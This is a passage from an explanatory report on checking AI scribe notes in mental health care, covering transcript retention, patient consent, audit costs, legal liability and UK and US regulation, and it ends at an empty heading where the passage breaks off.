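England has national systems that could reveal problems after rollout. NHS staff can record safety incidents through the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, and the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, collects reports of faulty medical devices through its Yellow Card scheme. But scribes that only transcribe and summarise generally don't count as medical devices, and a busy clinician may not see a wrong sentence in a note as a safety incident. Healthwatch England has asked regulators to agree on which body patients can contact about a problem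 with a scribe.

Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the third version of NHS England's guidance places more emphasis on incident reporting, monitoring after deployment and reassessment when a product's functions change. A new language model could alter a product's notes even if its functions stay the same, so services would need to know about model changes too.

On 6 August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into the use of scribes in hospitals. Its early inquiries found signs that the systems for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet developed enough to identify new risks reliably (*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*). Investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety locally and nationally.

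The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it may reveal little about psychiatric wards, community mental health teams or children's services. Some of its findings could still apply in those settings, particularly on how reports of incidents reach vendors and other hospitals. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* describes the investigation as recently launched. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027 and has invited patients, families and staff to share their experiences before then.

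## What recordings, staff and money do these checks need?

Most of these checks need a recording or transcript of the appointment, and many mental health services delete both within days to protect patients. The checks also take reviewers' time, which a service with 50 clinicians could probably spare. A therapist working alone writes too few notes for an audit to show much.

### How long do services keep recordings?

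Retention policies differ widely. SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs*, Headway's *Scribe* and Spring Health's *How Your Session Recording Is (and Isn't) Used* describe scribes for therapists. HTN gives the policy for the Midlands Partnership pilot, and Commure sells a scribe for general medicine.

| Service | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| SimplePractice | Deleted once the transcript exists | Deleted when the therapist signs the note, or after 7 days |
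| Headway | Never stored | About 30 days |
| Spring Health | Deleted once the transcript exists | "A short period of time", then only a de-identified copy |
| Midlands Partnership (HTN) | 30 days, or until the clinician has checked it | The same |
| Commure | 6 years | 6 years |

SimplePractice deletes the transcript when the therapist signs the note, so nobody can compare the two afterwards. Since June 2026, the company has kept copies of some transcripts to improve its software. It removes names, dates and other identifiers from these copies, cuts every link to the client and therapist, and doesn't keep the note with them. Its staff could run the scribe again on one of these copies and check the new draft, but they couldn't find out whether the note in the client's record is right.

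Removing the dates also hides some errors. In SimplePractice's own example, a client's psychiatrist prescribed Prozac "last year", and the redaction removes "last year". A reviewer with the redacted transcript couldn't tell whether a note had the year wrong.

Headway comes closest to an outside check on real therapy notes. During the 30 days, a small group of trained employees may compare transcripts with the notes that therapists submitted and flag invented or incorrect details. The company doesn't say how many notes they read or what they have found. Because it stores no audio, the employees can't tell when the software misheard a word.

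British services are allowed to keep more recordings and transcripts than most of them do. NHS England says a service could delete both once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. An audit seems to fit that exception. But Hertfordshire Community NHS Trust tells patients that it keeps no audio.

### Why services delete them

Jennifer Kamrass wrote to her therapist on Talkspace about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. Two years later, her former employer subpoenaed all the messages, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*. The reporter, Annie Gilbertson, told Crisis Now that Kamrass was suing for pregnancy discrimination and that the subpoena came after her therapist became involved as an expert witness. A scribe's transcript of a spoken session would contain the same kind of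 detail, most of which a therapist would leave out of an ordinary progress note.

The vendor SimplePractice says it couldn't answer a subpoena for a retained transcript because it has no way to find the right one. That protects the client, but it would also keep an auditor from finding the transcript. Another vendor, Spring Health, says it doesn't release transcripts for legal purposes, but this is a company policy, and a court might not accept it while an identifiable transcript still exists.

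Hacking is the other risk. In Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026), Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, points out that systems can comply fully with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and still have major breaches. Removing names protects people less in therapy than elsewhere, because their stories may still identify them. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, raised this objection to SimplePractice's policy.

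The longer a service keeps transcripts, the more of them a breach could expose. If 50 clinicians each held 25 sessions a week, a service that deleted each transcript after 30 days would have about 5,400 on file at any time. A service that kept them for six years would have about 345,000.

### Asking patients

A patient may agree to let software write the note but not want a stranger to read the transcript, so a service should ask about the two separately. Some services don't yet explain the note-writing software properly. Kaiser clinicians told The Markup that the consent process doesn't cover how long the company stores recordings, where it stores them or who has access, partly because nobody has told the clinicians. Roth and Ayers also object to consent that covers only the recording, because the software may also be generating diagnostic impressions.

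Recording patients before they agree can lead them to leave their therapist. Michigan Public reports that Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, told her therapist she wanted to research an AI note-taker before agreeing to it. Halfway through the session she realised that the therapist's iPad was already recording, and she later found another therapist.

In England, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care, but they have to tell the patient and respect a refusal. The wording NHS England suggests includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A service that keeps some recordings for audit would have to change that promise. It would also have to give patients copies of their recordings on request, and pause deletion while it prepares them.

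Some of the patients whose notes most need checking may be unable to consent, for example during an acute psychotic episode. NHS England says the decision should rest on the patient's best interests if nobody has legal authority to decide for them and there is no sign that they objected earlier. A best-interests argument is easier to make for a tool that frees the clinician to listen than for an audit that mostly helps later patients.

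Recording may also change what patients say. Accurx warns of a "chilling effect", especially for people with paranoia or a history of trauma. Telling patients about a human reviewer could make this worse, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### Two US rules that complicate an audit

HIPAA generally lets a clinic use its own patients' records for its own operations, including assessing quality, but psychotherapy notes are an exception. The American Psychiatric Association describes these as notes that document or analyse a therapy session and that the clinician keeps apart from the medical record. Insurers may audit the medical record but not these notes.

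*Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a clinic to get the patient's written authorisation for almost any use of psychotherapy notes. It makes exceptions for the therapist's own use in treatment, the clinic's training programmes and the clinic's defence if the patient sues, but not for a routine quality audit. The clinic can't make treatment depend on the authorisation, and the patient can withdraw it.

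A progress note that a scribe drafts for the medical record falls outside this rule. The transcript is harder to classify because it documents a therapy session and a clinic would probably store it separately, but software produced it and nobody wrote it as a private reflection. SimplePractice lists psychotherapy notes among the things it does not retain, so it evidently treats transcripts as something else. Before starting an audit, a clinic should get a lawyer's view on this or ask patients for written authorisation.

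Federally assisted substance-use programmes have a separate rule with its own audit provision. According to FindLaw's text of the rule, a programme may let anyone it considers qualified review records on its premises if the reviewer agrees in writing to limits on how the records are used. Only reviewers acting for certain bodies, such as a government funder, an insurer or whoever controls the programme, may take copies. An outside psychiatrist working in the clinic could therefore compare notes with transcripts much more easily than a remote company could.

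According to the US health department, HHS, nobody can use records from an audit to investigate or prosecute a patient in these programmes without the patient's written consent or a court order. Patients must also consent specifically to the use or sharing of session notes that a counsellor keeps separately, much as they must for psychotherapy notes.

### Ways to keep less

**Brief retention** gives reviewers a few weeks to check any recording. A service can reduce the risk further by choosing its audit sample as soon as each appointment ends and deleting the other recordings once the clinician signs the note. At the 50-clinician service, a 2% sample is 25 sessions a week. If reviewers had 60 days to check each one, the service would store about 210 sampled sessions at a time. If a patient later disputed a note outside the sample, the service would have no recording to check it against.

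**A consented subset** contains only patients who agree to review. Modern Health offers a possible model for asking them. It leaves recording off by default, tells clients about it when they book and again by email, and lets them choose before each session. But patients who refuse may have notes with more errors. Suppose 70% of patients agree to an audit and 1% of their notes contain a severe error, while the rate among the other 30% is 5%. The audit would find a rate of 1%, but the true rate would be 2.2%. Eligibility rules can narrow the group further. Modern Health's feature is only for English-speaking adults, which excludes children and anyone who needs an interpreter.

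**Review inside the clinic's own system** avoids sending recordings to anyone else. Staff listen through an account that logs what they open and blocks downloads. The recordings still exist, so a court could demand them. Reviewers may also be gentler on a colleague's notes, and in a small town they may know the patient.

Simulated sessions contain no patient data, so a service can keep the recordings for years and share them with other services. But the service can't use them to check whether a real patient's note is correct or whether the microphone in a particular room works.

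An automated checker needs the least storage because it can read the transcript within minutes of the appointment. The service still has to keep the transcript until someone has dealt with any flag the checker raises. If the service then deletes the transcript, any error the checker missed is as hard to prove as it would be without a checker.

### A budget for 50 clinicians

The figures here are illustrative. Fifty clinicians who each hold 25 sessions a week for 46 weeks produce 57,500 notes a year, so a 2% audit covers 1,150. The assumed hourly cost is $60 for a trained reviewer and $100 for a clinician.

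| Check | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review every note for 2 minutes | 1,917 | $192,000 |
| 2% audit, 20 minutes a note | 383 | $23,000 |
| 2% audit, hearing each 50-minute session in full | 958 | $57,500 |
| Automated omission checker on every note, 5 minutes for each flag | 1,276 | $102,000 |

The shorter audit takes a little over eight hours a week, and listening to whole sessions takes about 21. Both figures would double if two people reviewed each note, and neither includes training or the time clinicians spend answering reviewers' questions.

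Twenty minutes is also a low estimate. The transcript of a 50-minute session could run to 7,000 words, which most people would need nearly half an hour to read. A reviewer with 20 minutes could search the transcript for the source of each statement in the note, but would probably miss omissions. A service mainly concerned about omissions should plan for closer to 958 hours.

The last row uses the multi-step checker that Fox and colleagues tested on real scribes' notes. It would flag about 15,300 notes a year at the error and flag rates they found in general medicine. Running it would cost about $26,000 at their 45 cents a note, and probably more for long therapy transcripts. Paying people to deal with the flags would cost three times as much as running the software.

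The clinicians' own review costs the most because it covers every draft, but it also corrects more errors per hour than an audit. If 2% of the drafts contain a severe error, there are 1,150 such errors a year. If clinicians caught a third of them, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, they would correct about 383, or one for every five hours of review. An auditor who checked 2% of the same drafts and missed nothing would find 23, or one for every 17 hours, so an audit is worth paying for only if its measurements are useful.

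Whether the service can spare the staff time for an audit depends on how much time the scribe saves. Kym Tolson, a therapist who also consults for the scribe company Berries, told Michigan Public that she now spends about two minutes per client on notes that used to take 15 to 20. If all 50 clinicians saved 13 minutes a note, the 383-hour audit would use up about 3% of the time saved. If they saved only the 34 seconds a note that Topaz and colleagues cite, it would use up about 70%, and listening to whole sessions would take more time than the scribe saved.

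### One therapist, 1,150 notes

A solo therapist with the same caseload writes 1,150 notes a year, so a 2% sample is 23 notes. If a reviewer finds no severe errors in them, the true rate could still be about 12%, or 140 notes a year with severe errors. To rule out a rate above 1%, the reviewer would have to check 299 notes, more than a quarter of the year's notes, and find no severe errors. That would take about 100 hours.

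Even the uninformative review of 23 notes would cost about $460 at the rate assumed above. Michigan Public reports that companies charge therapists $19 to $99 a month for AI scribes, so the review would cost about twice as much as a year of the cheapest one.

Yet solo therapists may need a check as much as anyone. ClearHealthCosts reports that AI notes offered through the practice management company Alma mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse that nobody had brought up in the session. Alma said it was working to correct the problem. A therapist who found one such line might blame a bad connection and delete it, without knowing that other therapists were deleting similar lines.

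### Pooling the cost

Checking is much more affordable if therapists who use the same version of the same product share a review. Reviewing 3,000 random notes from the group would take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000, or $6 a year each if 10,000 therapists split the cost. If the reviewers found no severe errors, the product's average rate of severe errors would probably be below 0.1%. A particular therapist's rate could still be higher, for example if they see mostly couples or have a bad microphone.

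With costs that low, the main obstacles are access to transcripts and finding someone willing to publish the results.

Vendors already have the access these checks need. ClearHealthCosts reports that 250,000 therapists use SimplePractice, so the company could draw a large sample even if only a small fraction use its scribe. A vendor has good reason to find errors before its customers do, but much less reason to publish them. An outside auditor working inside the vendor's system could solve that problem, if customers insisted on it.

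Professional bodies are more independent but have less access. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) publishes vendors' answers to questions about their scribes, such as PMHScribe's statement that it retains no raw audio, but says it has not investigated the quality of any tool. It could commission a shared set of simulated sessions without needing anyone's records. Therapists who hadn't paid could still read the results, so the money would probably have to come from general membership fees or a levy on subscriptions.

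Insurers have money and experience of auditing records. But they mostly audit to decide whether to pay, and a transcript would give them far more grounds for disputing a claim than a note does. A therapist might reasonably refuse to use a scribe if the client's insurer could read transcripts of the sessions. Insurers could help fund a pooled audit as long as they saw only the error rates.

Regional bodies look more promising in a public system. NHS England already tells organisations that lack the skills for its safety standards to get help from their integrated care board, the body that plans NHS services in an area. A board could employ a few reviewers for all its mental health providers. It would also bear some of the cost of errors, because it pays for both the appointment and any emergency visit that follows a missed risk.

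### What suits each size of service

A large health system can afford a random audit with extra high-risk notes, reviewers who work inside its own records system, and simulated sessions that it reruns after updates. It can also bargain with the vendor over what is stored and for how long, and should settle this before signing the contract. Dean Dorton, an accounting firm whose internal auditors have examined scribes in healthcare, warns that short retention or audio-only storage may prevent an organisation from checking notes against the encounter. The system should also tell staff in writing that managers won't use the audit to judge how they conduct therapy. Otherwise, clinicians who fear being overheard may stop using the scribe for their most difficult sessions, which would remove those sessions from the audit.

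A community clinic with ten clinicians writes 11,500 notes a year. If it checked a 2% sample, or 230 notes, and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3%. The clinic would probably learn more from a narrower audit that checks only whether the transcript supports each note's risk statement. This might take five minutes a note, so the clinic could check 600 notes in 50 hours. If it found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for risk statements would be 0.5%. The clinic could ask its regional body or vendor for evidence on the rest of the note.

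A solo therapist's best option is a product that someone else has tested properly, when one exists. Until then, a colleague could play a client for half an hour, take back an earlier statement, mention a relative's diagnosis, and check whether the scribe's note gets both right. Therapists are also used to letting supervisors hear their work. Upheal (2025) deletes audio by default but lets the therapist keep it for supervision, so a supervisor could compare one note a month with the recording if the client agrees. Twelve notes a year are too few to establish an error rate, but they could show which errors the therapist tends to miss.

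## Who is responsible if the checking moves?

A hospital can have a reviewer or an automated tool check notes without changing who is legally responsible for them. The clinician who signed the note still answers to a professional regulator, and the same employer or insurer usually pays if an error harms a patient. Changing either arrangement requires a contract or a new law.

### A missing suicide-risk assessment

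Suppose a patient, Daniel, tells his psychiatrist that he has thought about killing himself. The psychiatrist asks about plans, means and earlier attempts, decides that Daniel can safely go home, and agrees with him on whom to call if the thoughts get worse. The scribe leaves all of this out of the draft note, which the psychiatrist signs. Two weeks later, an emergency doctor finds nothing about suicide in the note and discharges Daniel, who then takes an overdose.

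The psychiatrist carried out the assessment but may struggle to prove it. A court would probably start from the record, and if the vendor deleted the transcript when the psychiatrist signed the note, as SimplePractice does, the best evidence for the defence is gone. The omission itself also counts against the psychiatrist. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, tells them in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that they are responsible for ensuring that AI-written notes are accurate and "do not omit potentially relevant information".

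Now suppose the hospital had also asked a reviewer to compare drafts with transcripts, and the reviewer missed the omission too.

| | Only the psychiatrist checks | A hospital reviewer also checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for the missing assessment | The psychiatrist | The reviewer and the psychiatrist |
| Who answers to a regulator | The psychiatrist for the note, and the hospital for how it uses the scribe | The same, but the hospital may also have to explain how it ran the check |
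| Who pays if Daniel wins a claim over the note | In the NHS, usually the hospital trust; in the US, usually the psychiatrist's or hospital's insurer | The same, unless a contract makes someone else contribute |

The extra check gives Daniel's lawyers more to examine. They could ask whether the reviewer had enough time, or whether earlier audits had shown that the scribe was leaving out risk assessments and nobody had acted. A cautious hospital might decide it is safer not to do the check. US law reduces this problem by keeping some quality reviews out of malpractice cases, but a hospital would need legal advice on whether its audit qualifies.

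### When is a scribe a medical device in the UK?

If Daniel's scribe were a medical device, its manufacturer would have to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. Most scribes now appear to fall outside that system. In MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July, the test is the product's intended purpose, which the regulator judges from the manufacturer's instructions, labelling and advertising. The guidance includes these examples:

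| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises an appointment for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter for review, using the transcript and the patient's record | No |
| Produces the same summary, but the manufacturer claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" with suggested diagnoses, and a warning not to rely on them | Yes |
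| Saves transcripts to the record without review, then orders tests by itself | Yes |

The MHRA doesn't discuss mental status examinations, which are harder to classify. It describes a summarising scribe as not intended to add information beyond what the clinician and patient discussed. A scribe that describes a patient's movements as "slowed" when nobody mentioned them has added information. If the manufacturer never intended this, the error wouldn't in itself make the product a medical device, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against known problems such as hallucination before relying on warnings. A vendor that advertised an automatic mental status examination would probably find it harder to argue that its product was only administrative.

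The same test applies to automated checkers. The MHRA's examples of products that are not devices include one that reminds clinicians about potentially missing data, so software that flagged Daniel's assessment as present in the transcript but missing from the note would probably not be a device. Software would probably count as a device if it flagged Maya's two "wired" days to her psychiatrist as suggesting bipolar disorder.

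A flag saying that nobody asked Maya about suicide falls in between, because the gap is in the appointment as well as the note. NHS England wants suppliers to limit the risk of users using a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't a registered device. A mental health service that wants this kind of flag should first settle the product's regulatory status with the vendor.

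In all five of the MHRA's examples of tools that are not medical devices, a clinician reviews the output. In its only example without review, the tool also orders tests, so it is unclear how the regulator would treat a scribe that only filed unreviewed notes. A trust that replaced the clinician's review with an automated checker couldn't assume its scribe was still outside medical device law.

### What the NHS asks of trusts and suppliers

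Two NHS safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to show that its product is safe. DCB0160 requires the organisation using it to do the same for its own setting, with a safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the hazards. NHS England also tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and lists missing critical information among the hazards to consider. Daniel's trust should therefore have anticipated an omission like his and written down how it would catch one.

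In their letter of 29 July, Thompson and Tallon tell NHS boards that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it. They also expect boards to consider automation bias, train staff, establish clear lines of accountability and check whether new functions have turned a product into a device. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may also look at staff training and incident reporting. The psychiatrist's signature alone doesn't show that a trust has met all of these expectations.

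Choosing a supplier from the national list does little to reduce a trust's responsibility. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* had 30 suppliers on 8 October 2026, up from 19 in January. NHS England checks only that each supplier's evidence is complete, and leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

It is also unclear whether suppliers still need device registration to join the registry. NHS England's procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required the lowest class of device registration, an NHS technology assessment and evidence of benefit. The current guidance calls for MHRA registration only "as applicable". Yet in *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary of that guidance, the law firm Bird & Bird says suppliers will generally need to register their products as devices.

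NHS England calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. It starts from the position that a trust or GP practice has a non-delegable duty of care, which it keeps even if it gives the work to somebody else. If nobody else is clearly liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the trust may have to pay, though it can then try to recover the money from the supplier. That could be difficult if the trust had customised the product, for example by writing a template with no section for risk.

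### The dispute over the July guidance

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, thinks the guidance leaves too much to the people using scribes. It argues that when a scribe omits something or contributes to harm, responsibility will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts instead of being shared under device regulation. The College calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include in a summary, which fairly describes what went wrong in Daniel's note.

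The college also objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them. The MHRA's examples support this, since the scribe that "guides diagnosis" has the same functions as one that isn't a device. The regulator reasons that a product doesn't become medical just because clinicians find it useful. Software that summarised a meeting of clinical experts might influence their decisions, but its purpose would still be to document the meeting.

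techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) defends the guidance on behalf of the technology industry. It argues that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as software that reads medical scans, and that treating scribes as devices was always a cautious interim position. Trusts can still make device status a condition of purchase. techUK's members have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the point about proportion is reasonable. A rule strict enough for a cancer-detection system could keep a useful note-taking tool away from clinicians for years.

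The change also removes less protection than it might seem to. According to SSLMCs, which advises GP practices, NHS England had required summarising scribes to have at least Class I status, the lowest device class. Only devices in the next class up, IIa, or higher need certification by an outside body. The government's commission on AI regulation found that manufacturers declare many AI products to be Class I themselves, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Class I status would not have shown that Daniel's scribe reliably kept risk assessments in its notes.

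Clinicians and trusts do lose the manufacturer's legal duties to monitor its product and report serious incidents. That matters because only the manufacturer sees errors from all its customers. A trust can write the same duties into its contract, but a small mental health provider may lack the bargaining power.

According to BMJ's *AI scribes*, critics, including some doctors, say the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. They also worry that some scribes discard sound the software treats as nonessential before transcription. The signing clinician couldn't detect that loss from the draft.

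Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training is worthwhile, but it leaves clinicians to do all the checking, and past attempts to train people out of automation bias have had little success.

### Liability and state law in the US

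An American patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that a clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused harm. Even if the signer bears full responsibility for the note, as Roth and Ayers conclude, someone else may pay the damages. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of clinicians they employ, and many states also let patients sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor supervision. A therapist in solo practice usually has only a personal insurance policy.

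Federal device law is unlikely to shift much of this responsibility to vendors. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative tools and some electronic records. Vendors generally treat scribes that only draft notes as outside the definition. Some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments is also excluded if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

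Medical Economics reported that most scribe contracts contain broad disclaimers, which further protect vendors. But a disclaimer binds the customer who signed the contract, not the patient, so Daniel could still try to sue the vendor. He would have to answer the argument that a psychiatrist had approved the note.

A liability cap could limit how much a therapist recovers from the vendor. Software contracts commonly cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year. For a scribe that costs $99 a month, the cap would be $1,188, however much a court awarded the patient.

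Some states have passed laws on AI in therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI to prepare client records, including therapy notes, if they keep "full responsibility" for the AI's outputs. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice of its purpose and give consent. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

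The Act requires the professional to review and approve any treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that the AI generates, but it doesn't explicitly require the professional to be the only person who checks an ordinary progress note. A clinic in Illinois could therefore have a reviewer compare notes with transcripts, but the therapist would remain responsible for the result.

The Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". It was aimed mainly at chatbots that act as therapists, but a scribe that infers that a client seemed "euphoric" might come close to violating this ban. An Illinois therapist would be safest switching off inferred observations. The Act's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers and counsellors but not physicians, so these rules wouldn't apply in the same way to a psychiatrist like Maya's.

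Texas goes further by requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with it, under a law that took effect in September 2025. Someone else could also check the records, but that couldn't replace the practitioner's review. A company selling one AI scribe nationwide therefore has to deal with several sets of rules. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI in Healthcare*, a study presented to the state's legislators, describes a "patchwork of binding and non-binding policy" and recommends specific requirements for human involvement.

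### Should clinicians have to confirm their review?

The Auditor General of Ontario found errors in the notes of all 20 approved AI scribes and recommended that the scribes make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. Doctors in Ontario already had guidelines to check their drafts, but didn't have to confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed only to explore the idea for future purchases.

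The same audit, published in May 2026, cited NHS England's device requirement as an example of how to reduce errors. Less than three months later, the MHRA confirmed that scribes used only for transcribing and summarising weren't devices.

Keeping a person in charge has broad support in Canada, where scribes also generally fall outside device regulation. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a meeting of health and industry figures who agreed that human review is still necessary, given the error rates. One participant warned that oversight shouldn't simply add to clinicians' burden. A national programme presented there supports about 1.2 million appointments a month, so compulsory confirmation, at one click per appointment, would add about 1.2 million clicks a month.

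A click records a clinician's claim to have reviewed the note, but it doesn't show how good the review was. The physicians in Biro's experiment who edited a faulty message but left the error in could honestly have ticked the box. A clinician who ticked it without reading the note would be in more trouble than if there were no box, because a regulator might treat a false confirmation as dishonesty, which is often more serious than a mistake.

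A narrower question would be more useful. If the software asked Daniel's psychiatrist "Did you assess suicide risk today?", the psychiatrist would answer yes, and the software could point out that the note contained no assessment. Maya's clinician would answer no, which contradicts "Denies suicidal ideation" in her note. Clinicians would supply something they know, and the software would check it against the note. This would still need testing, because clinicians who see the question 14 times a day may start answering it automatically.

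### Sharing responsibility by contract

Confirmation gives the clinician more responsibility, while the UK's commission wants to spread it. The commission, chaired by a hospital doctor and a GP, published its recommendations in September 2026. HTN reports that it proposed a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out which risks each side controls, so that frontline staff aren't left with all the responsibility once a product is in use. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

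The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This doesn't yet change what a court would do. Many of the proposals concern medical devices, so they may do less for AI scribes that fall outside the definition of a medical device, though the commission also wants that definition updated. England's safety investigator, HSSIB, supports the emphasis on shared responsibility.

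Medical Protection welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI fails. It thinks whoever can best control a risk should be responsible for it. Medical Protection helps doctors fight claims, so it has a financial interest in moving liability away from them. But the principle would also give vendors a reason to fix errors that they can prevent more easily than thousands of clinicians can catch.

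A contract could apply this principle to Daniel's case fairly precisely. The vendor could agree to test whether its summaries keep risk assessments, warn the hospital before changing the model, and pay an agreed share of damages if the draft left out an assessment that was in the transcript. The hospital could agree to audit risk statements and give clinicians time to respond to flags. The psychiatrist would remain responsible for the clinical judgment and for correcting the note when somebody pointed out the omission.

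Such a clause works only if someone keeps the transcript long enough to show what the draft omitted. If the vendor controls deletion, it also controls the evidence for claims against it. The contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve the recording and transcript as soon as either side learns of a serious incident. Daniel's overdose came two weeks after his appointment, so a seven-day deletion rule would have erased both before the overdose happened.

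### Would anyone still be accountable?

A serious objection to moving the check is that each party may leave it to the others. The vendor might assume that the hospital audits the notes, the hospital might assume that the psychiatrist reads them, and the psychiatrist might trust the automated checker. A signature at least identifies one person. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs report that people wanted reassurance that accountability would remain clear.

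Defenders of outside checks can reply that a signature without an effective review already leaves a gap. If Daniel's psychiatrist signed from memory at the end of a long day, Daniel's family knows whom to blame, but the signature did nothing to prevent the overdose. Holding the psychiatrist responsible might encourage more careful reading, but it can't bring back a forgotten detail or give the psychiatrist more time.

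The reply is persuasive about preventing harm, but it doesn't show that outside checkers would be more accountable. A vendor's built-in checker could also fail unnoticed, and the vendor could disclaim responsibility. The objection is strongest against removing the clinician's signature, which none of the British, Canadian or Illinois proposals would do. In the NHS, Daniel could also still claim against a trust. An American client of a solo therapist could be worse off, because the therapist's insurance might be the only realistic source of compensation.

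Much depends on whether each check is assigned to a named person with the evidence, time and authority to act. If an automated checker flagged Daniel's note, the psychiatrist could be responsible for answering the flag, and one manager for making sure that someone answered it within a day. The log would record who received the warning and what they did. If the hospital had switched the checker on without assigning the flags to anyone, the objection would be correct.

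A hospital can assign these jobs itself, but it can't change whom a medical regulator holds responsible or make a vendor liable to patients. Making vendors liable may need new product liability law. Medical Protection was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation to update that law.

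## What evidence would show that a safety net works?

The best evidence would be a randomised trial showing fewer severe errors in signed notes at clinics with the safety net than at clinics without it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, in mental health or elsewhere. Smaller studies can show which errors a check finds, but not whether patients end up with more accurate records.

### Counting the errors that remain

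The main outcome should be the number of severe errors left in signed notes per 1,000 appointments. Reviewers would measure this by comparing signed notes with recordings, using the same standard in every clinic. Otherwise, a difference between clinics could come from different instructions to reviewers, which strongly affected the error count in Fox and colleagues' audit.

The error count should include notes from every appointment, whether or not AI drafted them. If an annoying checker led psychiatrists to write their hardest notes themselves, the remaining AI-drafted notes would contain fewer errors even if the checker caught none.

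A count on the day of signing would leave out corrections made later because of audits or patients' complaints. Reviewers could instead judge each note as it stands 14 days after the appointment.

The trial also needs a rule for what counts as one error. Fox and colleagues reduced 618 findings to about 265 distinct errors by grouping those that a single correction would fix, but to between 352 and 529 by grouping similar descriptions. Counting the corrections a note needs is probably more useful for a clinic.

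### Why satisfaction and time saved are poor substitutes

Two pilots in British children's services show that clinicians' satisfaction with AI-written notes is weak evidence of the notes' accuracy. Stanton, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry*, studied ten clinicians at a child and adolescent mental health clinic in north-west London. The clinicians wrote their notes manually for two weeks, then used an AI scribe called Anathem for ten weeks. Median paperwork time per appointment fell from 27 minutes to 10, and the share of responses expressing satisfaction with the notes' accuracy rose from 13% to 92%.

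The study reports no comparison of notes with recordings. The team kept a log of fabrications and other inaccuracies but published no error rate, and the software couldn't measure how much clinicians edited the notes. The rise in satisfaction is also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Each clinician rated manual notes only once, so the 13% for manual notes was probably one clinician out of eight. Clinicians rated the scribe after each use, and one of them accounted for 38% of the sessions.

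*Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Child and Adolescent Mental Health* (Stanton, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger pilot that found the opposite pattern. It covered 37 clinicians and 1,085 appointments, half of them with an AI scribe. Paperwork took 28% less time with the scribe, but satisfaction with accuracy was only 69%, compared with 85% for manual notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Without an error count, we can't tell whether the notes were less accurate than in the first pilot or the clinicians were harder to please.

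Overall quality scores can also hide lower accuracy. In the Australian outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-drafted notes scored higher than clinicians' notes overall but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had almost no correlation (0.07).

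If clinicians trusted the safety net and stopped reading the notes, they would make fewer edits even if the notes had just as many errors, so a trial could not rely on edit rates. Error reports are no more reliable as a measure. For example, Dai and colleagues found that 18.5% of clinicians' safety-related comments concerned medication, but that share would stay the same if every kind of error doubled.

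### Time to correction, harm and workload

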